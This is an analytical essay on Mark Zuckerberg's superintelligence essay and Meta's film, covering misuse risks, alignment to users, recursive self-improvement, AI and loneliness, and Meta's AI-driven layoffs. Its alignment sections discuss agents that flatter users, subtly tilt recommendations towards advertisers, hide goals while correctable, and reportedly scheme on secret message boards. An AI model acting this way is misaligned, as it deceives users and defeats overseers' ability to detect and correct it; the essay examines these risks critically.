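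Some of his other proposals are in tension. He wants labs to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but he also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user's agent is doing. Labs also cannot monitor an open model that runs on somebody else's computer. There are good reasons to want privacy and open models, but both make it harder to catch the misuse he wants labs to report.

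OpenAI also accepts that powerful AI will spread, and expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called the time before this happens a "defenders window", when the strongest AI can help defenders. On this view, restricting a model gives defenders time to make repairs but does not keep its abilities secret for ever. OpenAI's dispute with Zuckerberg over cybersecurity is then mostly about how long defenders should have access before everyone else. He would keep the delay very short because he fears that holding back American models for even a month could let foreign ones overtake them.

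Biology is much less favourable to defenders. A pathogen spreads by itself, but scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which arrived remarkably fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation in Britain and the United States. Giving potential victims superintelligence would not undo one attacker's success the way an update can fix a software flaw. The number of users also matters, because if three billion people had such a system and only one in ten million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 300 potential attackers.

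Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical risks. He calls for "additional humility" because history gives few clues about the size of these risks, and says labs should keep working to reduce them in their models. He also wants governments to speed up the approval of treatments and to control the production of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He finds some reassurance in the fact that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks.

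This evidence comes from a period when making such a compound took considerable skill. If AI supplied the skill, more people could do it, and the past restraint of those who already had the skill would be weak evidence of how the newcomers would behave. Zuckerberg adds that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Daly called this "a terrible standard for events that are rare but catastrophic". Platformer noted that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would deal with an engineered pandemic or another harm that people cannot learn from and correct in time. Waiting for harmful examples is even riskier with open-weight models, because a lab could not recall them after the first warning sign.

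Faster vaccines and controls on materials would help regardless of who has the strongest AI. But they are ordinary public safety measures and don't support the claim that wide access itself protects people. In biology, Zuckerberg relies on governments and labs to restrict dangerous things, and his remaining disagreement with more cautious companies is about how much to restrict and how early.

### Agents that serve their users' goals

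Zuckerberg also redefines alignment to mean that an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than its developer's. In his view, most labs use the word for enforcing one central set of values. He cites a leading model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If the story is accurate, his complaint is fair, since people disagree about school tests and an AI company has no special authority to settle the question.

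Other goals are harder to defend. Austin asked what an agent should do for someone who values bullying, harassment and misinformation, or who wants a strategy for oppressing a whole community. Zuckerberg allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but he doesn't say where they lie. A company has to set them, and doing so will apply some values to everyone. Meta therefore cannot avoid the centralised decisions he criticises other labs for making, though it can make fewer of them.

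Advertising further complicates the promise. PPC Land noted that the essay never uses the word "advertising", although advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Austin warned that people should not trust a personal assistant if advertisers can pay to influence its recommendations. Such an agent would serve advertisers as well as the user, who might never notice. Someone who asked for a hotel and got a pleasant one couldn't tell whether the agent had passed over a better or cheaper hotel whose owner had paid nothing.

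Zuckerberg argues that users would notice if agents acted against their interests, and that people won't trust or adopt agents that do. He concludes that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This is the boldest claim in the essay, because he is relying on the market to solve a research problem.

Daly called the argument circular. "Billions of people used Facebook," he wrote. "Adoption only proves adoption." The conclusion would follow if people never adopted untrustworthy agents, but nobody has reason to believe that. People adopt products that seem trustworthy, that are free, or that their friends already use. Many keep using services they distrust because leaving would be inconvenient.

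Users detect some kinds of failure more easily than others. They are good at spotting visible ones, such as a booking for the wrong day or a feature that makes pictures of them without asking. Meta sometimes acts on what they find, as it did after the complaints about Muse Image. Mass use improves products in this way because millions of customers quickly discover many faults that a small team of testers would miss.

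Flattery is different, because people often enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Tests on a small number of users before the release had suggested that they liked it. An agent that praises a bad business plan may get a better rating than one that points out the flaws, and the user may not discover the mistake until the money is gone. A company that uses ratings or time spent to judge whether its agents are aligned can therefore train them to flatter.

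Deception that benefits somebody else can be too slight for any one person to notice. If an agent tilted two in every 100 recommendations towards an advertiser, a typical user would notice nothing, but the tilt would alter 20,000 choices across a million recommendations. An auditor could find the pattern by giving the agent many near-identical requests and comparing the answers. Billions of users cannot easily do this because each sees only their own conversations, and a fully private mode would make it harder for outsiders to gather the evidence.

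An AI system with hidden goals might behave well for as long as people could correct it. Ordinary use would then produce a long record of good behaviour and no warning. Developers have better tools than users for finding such goals, including access to the model's internal activity and logs, but they still miss things. Platformer cited reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Someone using an agent to plan dinner is unlikely to notice what specialists overlooked.

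The agents' abilities will also change after people adopt them. Someone may start using an agent that can plan recipes and find a few years later that it runs their finances, though they never decided to trust it that far. Adoption by billions of people is therefore partly a measure of how much harm a failure could do.

### If one lab's AI becomes 100 times as effective

Zuckerberg himself describes the most serious threat to a balance of power, which is recursive self-improvement. AI systems improve AI systems, so each gain speeds up the next. He writes in Meta's essay that any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He imagines an AI that finds ways to get "100x or more intelligence" from each gigawatt of electricity. A system with a small part of the world's computing power could then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined,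 and become the single superintelligence that he wants to prevent.

His arithmetic is right if the lab keeps the gain to itself. If the world has 100 units of compute and one lab makes its single unit 100 times as effective, the lab has the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for the rest of the world. With the same gain, a lab that owns five units has the equivalent of 500 against 95, or about 84% of the total. In general, a lab with a share *s* of the world's compute and a gain of *k* times ends up with *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the world's effective compute. The table gives the result for other shares and gains.

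| Lab's share of the world's compute | After a gain of 2 times | After a gain of 10 times | After a gain of 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

A lab with a tenth of the world's compute would need only a tenfold gain, not a 100-fold one, to pass everyone else combined. Nobody knows whether one lab could make such a leap alone, and Daly complained that Zuckerberg offers no mechanism, probability or timetable for it. Effective compute also isn't the same as power, because a lab with 84% of it would still need factories to build its inventions and time to run experiments. Still, the calculation shows that distributing agents and computing power widely would not by itself preserve a balance, because one unshared discovery could undo it.

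Zuckerberg's simplest answer is that several labs might achieve recursive self-improvement at about the same time. Suppose that two labs each have 5% of the world's compute and both make the 100-fold gain. Each then has about 46% of effective compute, and the rest of the world shares about 8%. The two companies or their AI systems could check each other, but the individuals whom Zuckerberg wants to favour would have hardly any power. He concedes that there may be no way to expect such systems to be benevolent if people do not direct them.

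It is also unclear how close together "around the same time" would have to be. Zuckerberg says innovations in AI spread within months, but he also calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". If efficiency doubled every month, a lab two months ahead would have a fourfold advantage, and if it doubled every week, a lab eight weeks ahead would have a 256-fold advantage. The pace of copying that keeps today's labs level could be far too slow once AI systems were making the improvements.

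His other answer is that people must direct the significant majority of intelligence. Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. If he means a majority of the hardware, this doesn't work. Suppose 90% of the world's compute serves people and 10% goes to self-improving AI. If the self-improving systems then get 100 times as much out of their compute and don't share the improvement, they have the equivalent of 1,000 units against people's 90. People would keep a bare majority only if self-improvement used no more than about 1% of the hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the "substantial amount" he says a lab needs to stay competitive.

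The plan could work if labs passed the gains on quickly. With the same split of hardware, people's agents would need to become at least 11 times as effective to match the self-improving systems, and about 33 times as effective to make up three-quarters of the total. Sharing a better algorithm might be easy, which is the strongest argument for Zuckerberg's view that labs should not keep powerful models to themselves. But a lab would need time to test such a large improvement before giving it to billions of people, and the imbalance would remain until then. Those people would also be relying on agents that the self-improving AI had helped to design.

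Zuckerberg writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" directing and advancing its own goals. He does not consider this harmful in itself as long as people keep the balance of power. The definition is too strong, because a lab could have AI systems run experiments towards a target that people had set and require people to approve each change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment.

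Zuckerberg also wants some oversight. He says all labs should carefully watch such a system's objectives and their own ability to control it, and coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. He doesn't say what would count as a sign, who would look for it or whether the labs would stop. This precaution depends on the technical work of understanding and controlling AI that he had played down earlier in the essay, and it would matter most when competition made it hard to slow down. Daly noticed another awkward result, which is that a handful of companies would build and own overwhelming compute in order to stop anyone from controlling it.

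### Agreed limits as an alternative

By the end of November, Meta's rivals were proposing something different. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarised the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but they would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

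They share more of Zuckerberg's outlook than his essay suggests. They too say that AI should empower people, and write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, which changed ordinary life as access spread, though unevenly. Neither text fits Zuckerberg's description of rivals who think safety requires an extreme concentration of power.

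Zuckerberg and OpenAI disagree about whether spreading AI is enough to make it safe. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted Altman and Brockman's view that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Giving everyone such a system would not solve that problem. After a 100-fold gain, OpenAI would ask whether people could still monitor the result before any lab went further, while Zuckerberg would want as many people as possible to have it.

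In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that labs must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, he wrote that the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models, and on whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Zuckerberg, by contrast, treats delay itself as a danger. He writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-term national security problem than any specific issue that arises in its development. Some of his own staff may disagree. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development, and Platformer reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president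 of AI research, was among them.

OpenAI's proposal also has practical problems. It favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that this score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models could therefore have the same score and very different abilities. A limit on capability also wouldn't prevent hotel recommendations that favour an advertiser, or stop a booking agent from cancelling other people's classes.

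Labs could in principle agree on a limit and still give everyone access to everything below it. But somebody has to set the limit, and Zuckerberg has reason to worry that a few large companies would set it to suit themselves. Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that did not. If one lab ignored the limit while the others kept to it, that lab could become the single dominant power that Zuckerberg fears.

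## The claim that AI will not make people less connected

The narrator of Meta's film rejects the idea that AI will make people less connected, on the grounds that Meta's apps have been bringing people together for 22 years. Researchers have tested both the claim about the past and the forecast, often by paying people to give something up for a few weeks.

"Connected" can mean several things. Someone with 800 Facebook friends may see nobody all week, and may or may not feel lonely. Researchers therefore usually measure loneliness separately from how many people someone meets.

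### What happens when people leave Facebook or Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. A comparison group deactivated for only a day. The four-week group freed up about an hour a day and reported spending more time watching television alone, but also more time with friends and family. They did not report meeting significantly more friends in person, and an overall index of social interaction barely changed. They were slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. The effect on loneliness was less clear.

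*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. About a quarter of them deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the rest for only the first week. Meta's researchers took part, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

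The table shows how much each break improved people's well-being or mood, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores vary.

| Experiment | People who finished | Time away | Comparison group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 1 day | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 0.041 |

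These effects are small. The 2020 Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

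The 2020 experiment measured happiness, depression and anxiety, so it provides little direct evidence about connection. But software on some participants' phones recorded their app use. About three-quarters of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. If leaving Instagram did improve people's mood, it was probably not because they saw more of their friends. Participants could keep using WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, the Meta apps most useful for staying in touch with people far away.

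Evidence also suggests that people value these networks. In 2018 the typical user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After four weeks away, people asked for at most 14% less to stay off for another month. One participant, a self-described introvert, "felt very cut off from people that I like". But on average, people with less offline company gained more from leaving, the opposite of what one would expect if Facebook mainly helped isolated people.

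The price people ask to give up social media is an imperfect measure of its benefit to them, because they may also want payment for breaking a habit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about a third of social media use to addiction. About 80% of the people who left Facebook in 2018 said that the break had been good for them, even though many had wanted a lot of money to take it.

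Among teenagers, online and offline friendship often go together. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 1,598 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that their sense of belonging online was linked to their sense of belonging offline.

### What a few weeks away cannot show

A social network is useful because other people are on it, which makes its value hard to measure by removing one person. Suppose a woman found an old school friend on Facebook in 2009 and they have spoken by phone ever since. If she leaves Facebook for a six-week experiment, the friendship will survive and researchers will record no loss, although Facebook made the friendship possible.

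The error can also go the other way. If her running club arranges everything in a Facebook group, she may miss several runs while she is off Facebook. If everyone left, the club would switch to email and she wouldn't miss any. A short experiment can therefore understate what Facebook has given people and overstate what they would lose if it disappeared. It also leaves out the friends who wanted to reach her during those six weeks.

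The 2018 experiment included only people who would leave Facebook for less than $102, or 61% of those the researchers asked. A migrant whose whole family is on Facebook might well have refused, and the narrator means people like him by "the ones who couldn't be near". It is somewhat reassuring that participants who asked for more money did not respond in systematically different ways from those who asked for less.

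Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet. Allcott and colleagues report that access to Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations in this comparison. Because the study compared whole colleges, the estimate includes the effect of students' friends joining at the same time. But Facebook then had no news feed and few users outside colleges, so the result may not apply to the modern app.

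The narrator is right that Meta's apps put people in touch. The experiments provide no evidence that this makes regular American users happier on average, and if anything suggest the reverse. Nobody has measured the effect of the full 22 years.

### Meta's record with young users

Meta has also been taken to court over its treatment of its youngest users. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in a case the state had brought over children's safety on its apps. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Meta said it would appeal. It argues that young people's mental health has many causes, and points to protections such as Instagram accounts with stricter settings for teenagers.

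As TNW noted, Meta was still fighting child-safety lawsuits when the film appeared. Its later $10 billion settlement with state attorneys general does not by itself resolve claims by families or school districts, and it does not show how a court would have ruled.

The research partly supports Meta's defence, because an average effect of 0.04 or 0.06 standard deviations is far too small to explain a serious illness. But the average effect can be small even if a few people are severely harmed. The deactivation experiments of 2018 and 2020 also provide little evidence about children, since everyone in the 2020 study was an adult, and they did not examine whether strangers could use the apps to reach a child.

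Meta's early conduct with chatbots is more relevant to the forecast. In its coverage of the film, Engadget noted that an internal Meta policy had once suggested that chatbots could have "sensual" conversations with minors. Reuters revealed the policy in August 2025. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them. Later that month, the company said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

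The fault lay in Meta's rules, not in a chatbot's failure to follow them. The episode also counts against Zuckerberg's argument in the essay that users will notice when AI works against their interests. The policy became public because a reporter obtained it, and a child who enjoyed such a conversation would have had no reason to complain.

### AI companions and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to as a friend, partner or confidant. Zuckerberg suggested in a 2025 podcast interview that AI might help people who want more friends than they have, though he doubted that it would replace human company.

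There is reasonable evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a comparison group. The comparison group also became less lonely, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of such research, says that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

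Comparing an AI companion with a stranger sets a low standard for friendship. The same review describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared talking to the companion app Replika with playing word games in a three-week trial with 183 people. It found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

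Survey results are gloomier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI companions must have had human friends too.

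Gallup warned that its findings could not show what caused the loneliness. A teenager who moves to a new town may feel lonely and start talking to a chatbot. Another may talk to a chatbot every evening, stop answering friends' messages and become lonely as a result. A third may be lonely because of a family problem that also keeps them awake at night with only a chatbot to talk to. All three would look the same in a single survey. Gallup also found that young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, and background differences like this might also affect how they use AI.

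Research on Facebook shows how misleading such correlations can be. In the 2018 experiment, the correlation between Facebook use and poor well-being was almost three times as large as the effect researchers found by randomly assigning people to leave. Dividing the AI correlations by three would not reliably correct them, because in the 2020 data the non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

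Following the same people over time can help separate cause from effect, since a cause should come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, according to a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other, though the result depends on the measure and Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory.

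*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. People who stayed closely involved with chatbots had lower well-being, seemingly mainly because they spent less time with other people. But the researchers took both time with people and well-being from the follow-up survey, so they could not tell which had changed first. Unhappiness may have led people to spend less time with others. Almost two-thirds of the original group did not answer again, and those who did may have been unusual.

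### Everyday chatbot use

Most people use chatbots for advice, information and writing rather than friendship. In early 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al.) reported a four-week trial that covered both kinds of conversation. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

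People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, after accounting for time spent, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People who discussed personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. Across the whole trial, participants became a little less lonely and also socialised a little less. Everyone used a chatbot, so these changes might have come from something else, such as holidays or the season.

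The trial is best known for finding that heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers accounted for people's starting levels, but participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot rather than being randomly assigned it, so this finding has the same weakness as one from an ordinary survey. For example, somebody whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness.

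*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on other devices. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

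People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The people who gave up AI also reported more in-person contact and more social support, and they spent about as much time working as before. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered.

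Some participants explained that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people for help, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. But asking a relative for a recipe can lead to a half-hour phone conversation, and people have less reason to call if a chatbot has already answered their question.

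The result needs to be replicated. Participants knew they had given up AI, and may have made an effort to spend more time with other people instead. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group, although the estimates stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The two-week group also earned far more money, which might have cheered them up, but their general mood did not improve significantly. As in the Facebook research, participants gave up the technology while the people around them kept it.

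On this evidence, the narrator's flat denial is too confident. The best experiment on everyday assistants found that AI made regular users slightly lonelier over two weeks. The effect might grow as agents such as Meta's Muse take over more of the errands people used to help each other with, or it might shrink as people find new reasons to meet. Short conversations with AI companions can comfort people, but researchers have not established whether months of use make users lonelier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported lower well-being among people with small social networks who went to companions for emotional support. These people also have the most to gain if companions work.

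None of these trials tested AI meant to bring people together. With such AI, the narrator might be right. Zhao and colleagues recommend that developers design assistants to support contact between people. An assistant could start by suggesting that someone who wants a recipe call the relative who makes the dish best.

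## The claim that AI will not leave people behind at work

The narrator of Meta's film also denies that AI will leave people behind. He gives no reason, but Zuckerberg gives several in the essay, where he predicts that AI will increase employment over time. Meta had spent the months before the film cutting jobs and testing how much of its employees' work AI could do.

### Meta's job cuts in 2026

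In January, Zuckerberg said he was starting to see "a single very talented person" finish projects that used to need big teams (Fortune, 2026). The same month, he and his senior executives drew up a plan to reorganise the company around AI agents, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, which Meta called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with waves of layoffs in May and November.

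Meta told its staff about the first wave of layoffs on 23 April. In a memo quoted in *Meta to cut 8,000 jobs, 10% of staff* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026), Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, said Meta would lay off about 8,000 people and close around 6,000 open roles. She cited efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making", which Bloomberg took to mean spending on AI (*Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs*, 2026). Meta was therefore citing the cost of AI, not claiming that AI could already do these people's work.

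Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave on the night before the May layoffs. Reuters could not find out why, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). The agents' results may have been part of the reason. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the investigation, reports that code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen 220% in a year, but changes that reached users had risen only 36%. Major technical and security incidents were up 40%, and staff spent 70% more time fixing them. A team that loses 60% of its members has to produce two and a half times as much per person to maintain its output, which is far more than a 36% gain.

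In July, Zuckerberg told employees that over the previous four months agents had not improved as fast as Meta had expected, according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He predicted better results within three to six months. In a June memo, he had said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, which left room for smaller cuts that year and larger ones in 2027. Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026) reported that in the same memo he admitted "mistakes" in the overhaul and warned that Meta would almost certainly make more.

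Meta confirmed that Project OT existed but told Reuters that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario, and that the scenarios had always included moving people to other work. Stan reports that 7,000 people moved into AI roles in the week of the layoffs, while Tech Brew reports that Meta reassigned about 6,500 engineers to a new AI unit. Many of the engineers called themselves "draftees", and one described the team as "literally the gulag". *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the overhaul would eventually affect about a fifth of Meta's employees.

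Meta also announced in April that it would record the clicks and keystrokes of its American staff to train AI agents. Many employees feared that they were training their own replacements. After weeks of complaints, Meta scaled back the programme in June. Over roughly the same period, the share of favourable answers in its staff survey fell from 74% to 55%.

Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 people affected by the May cuts. When it released a film about betting on people, it had roughly 67,500 employees, not counting those 8,000.

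### The lawsuit over employees on leave

Twenty-six employees sued Meta on 13 July, ten days before the film appeared. All had taken protected leave, many for a pregnancy or a new child, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). They allege that Meta chose whom to lay off with the help of systems that monitored keystrokes and other activity and counted how much each person used AI. If such a system measured six months of activity, someone on leave for three of them would record half as much as an equally productive colleague who worked throughout. Dividing each total by the time worked would remove the difference, but the employees say Meta made no allowance for leave.

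Meta replied that the claims lacked merit and that people, not AI, had made the decisions. It gave the court a declaration from Linh Doan, one of its human-resources directors, who said managers had used neutral criteria, including job level, skills and past performance ratings. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Doan also denied that Meta had selected any of the 26 because of leave or disability.

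The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a manager could have made every decision personally and still relied on a rating that counted an employee's leave against them. According to Carrier Management (2026), the case appears to be the first of its kind against a major American company, and the employees also object to performance reviews that depended partly on how much they had adopted AI.

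Even so, 26 people's experiences cannot establish that the layoffs fell hardest on employees who had taken leave. That would require comparing those employees' layoff rate with that of colleagues in similar jobs, and only Meta has the figures.

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to pause the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the employees had not shown they were likely to win. He also thought money could make up for most of the harm. He was more concerned about four employees with work visas, who would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. On 24 August he said the employees were also unlikely to get a longer-lasting order, according to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. He thought the claims were probably better suited to private arbitration,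 where the employees could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. There appears to have been no final ruling by early December.

### Why Zuckerberg expects more jobs

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one purpose will mean giving up another. If people can use it to invent extremely valuable things, he argues, they will do that before they automate existing jobs. He also expects people to keep finding new wants, and new jobs to serve them. Nobody worked as an app developer a generation ago, for example. He imagines one-person studios that design toys or furniture, and "personal biologists" who put together treatments for individual patients. He expects more companies, though each may have fewer employees.

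He does not claim any of this is guaranteed. He says people and the economy will have a much harder transition if the labs that focus on automating office work take the lead. He also writes that "recent statistics" suggest people's abilities could grow at least as fast as automation. PPC Land points out that he does not say which statistics.

The prediction that invention will come first fits poorly with how Meta has used its own compute. PPC Land gives the example of Advantage+, Meta's system for automating advertising campaigns, which does work that specialists in buying advertising used to do. Its annualised revenue was more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That figure may overstate how much human work it has replaced, because some of its customers may be small businesses that could never have afforded a specialist. But Project OT was also a plan to use AI on existing jobs,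 and Meta was working on it for half of the year in which Zuckerberg wrote the essay.

There is a commercial reason for this. A company that automates a job knows roughly how much it will save, because it already pays somebody to do the work. An invention may be worth far more or nothing, and finding out can take years.

Zuckerberg's argument about new wants is stronger. Most people once worked on farms, and as machines took over that work, people found other things to do that farmers could hardly have imagined. But the change took generations, so many families had time to adjust as children chose different work from their parents. The machines of the time also couldn't do the new work, whereas a superintelligence could design the toys and formulate the treatments itself. New wants will create new work, but people will get it only if they can do it better or more cheaply than AI, or if customers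 prefer a human.

If companies become smaller, employment holds steady only if their number grows fast enough. If the average company shrinks from 100 people to ten, the economy needs ten times as many companies to employ the same number of people. Politis describes a similar change inside Meta, which began to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June. If pods of four replaced a team of 15, Meta would need almost four pods for each old team to preserve every job. Outside Meta, AI might let many people start businesses that they could not have raised the money for before, as Zuckerberg hopes, but those businesses would also need customers.

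### How low wages could fall

If Zuckerberg is right, compute will stay scarce and AI will leave some work to people because compute is more valuable elsewhere. People would then have jobs, but their pay would depend on how much compute it would take to replace them.

If an AI system needs 0.1 units of compute to do an hour of somebody's work, and each unit could earn $300 in another use, such as designing drugs, then replacing the worker for an hour costs 0.1 × $300, or $30. An employer will hire a person at $25 an hour, leaving the compute for drug design, but will use AI if the wage is $35. The worker can therefore earn up to $30 an hour, and the scarcity of compute has protected the job, as Zuckerberg says it will.

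Now suppose that AI becomes 100 times as efficient, the gain Zuckerberg imagines when he discusses self-improving AI. AI then needs only 0.001 units of compute to do an hour of the worker's job. If a unit still earns $300 elsewhere, replacing the worker costs 30 cents an hour. Compute is still scarce and has better uses, and the worker can still find a job, but only for less than 30 cents an hour.

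The result depends on what happens to the value of compute in its other uses, as the table shows.

| Compute needed to replace an hour of work | Value of one unit elsewhere | Most the worker can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | $300 | $30 |
| 0.001 units | $300 | $0.30 |
| 0.001 units | $3,000 | $3 |
| 0.001 units | $30,000 | $30 |

Zuckerberg's conclusion would hold in the last row. If the same improvement also makes AI 100 times as good at inventing things, and each invention stays as valuable as before, a unit of compute will be worth $30,000 and the worker can still earn $30. Zuckerberg seems to expect something like this, since he writes that the number of valuable things superintelligence can invent is "unlimited".

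But even if there is no limit to what can be invented, additional inventions can be worth less. People will probably pursue the best ideas first, and a drug that AI designs in an afternoon still needs trials and a factory. If 100 times as much inventing is worth only ten times as much, the worker is in the third row, earning at most $3. Meta and its rivals are also building data centres as fast as they can, which tends to lower the price of compute.

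Low wages would hurt less if AI also made most things cheaper. If all prices fell by 90%, a person earning $3 an hour could live as well as someone earning $30 does now. Food and clothes might get much cheaper, but rent depends partly on land, which AI cannot make more of, and data centres would compete with households for electricity.

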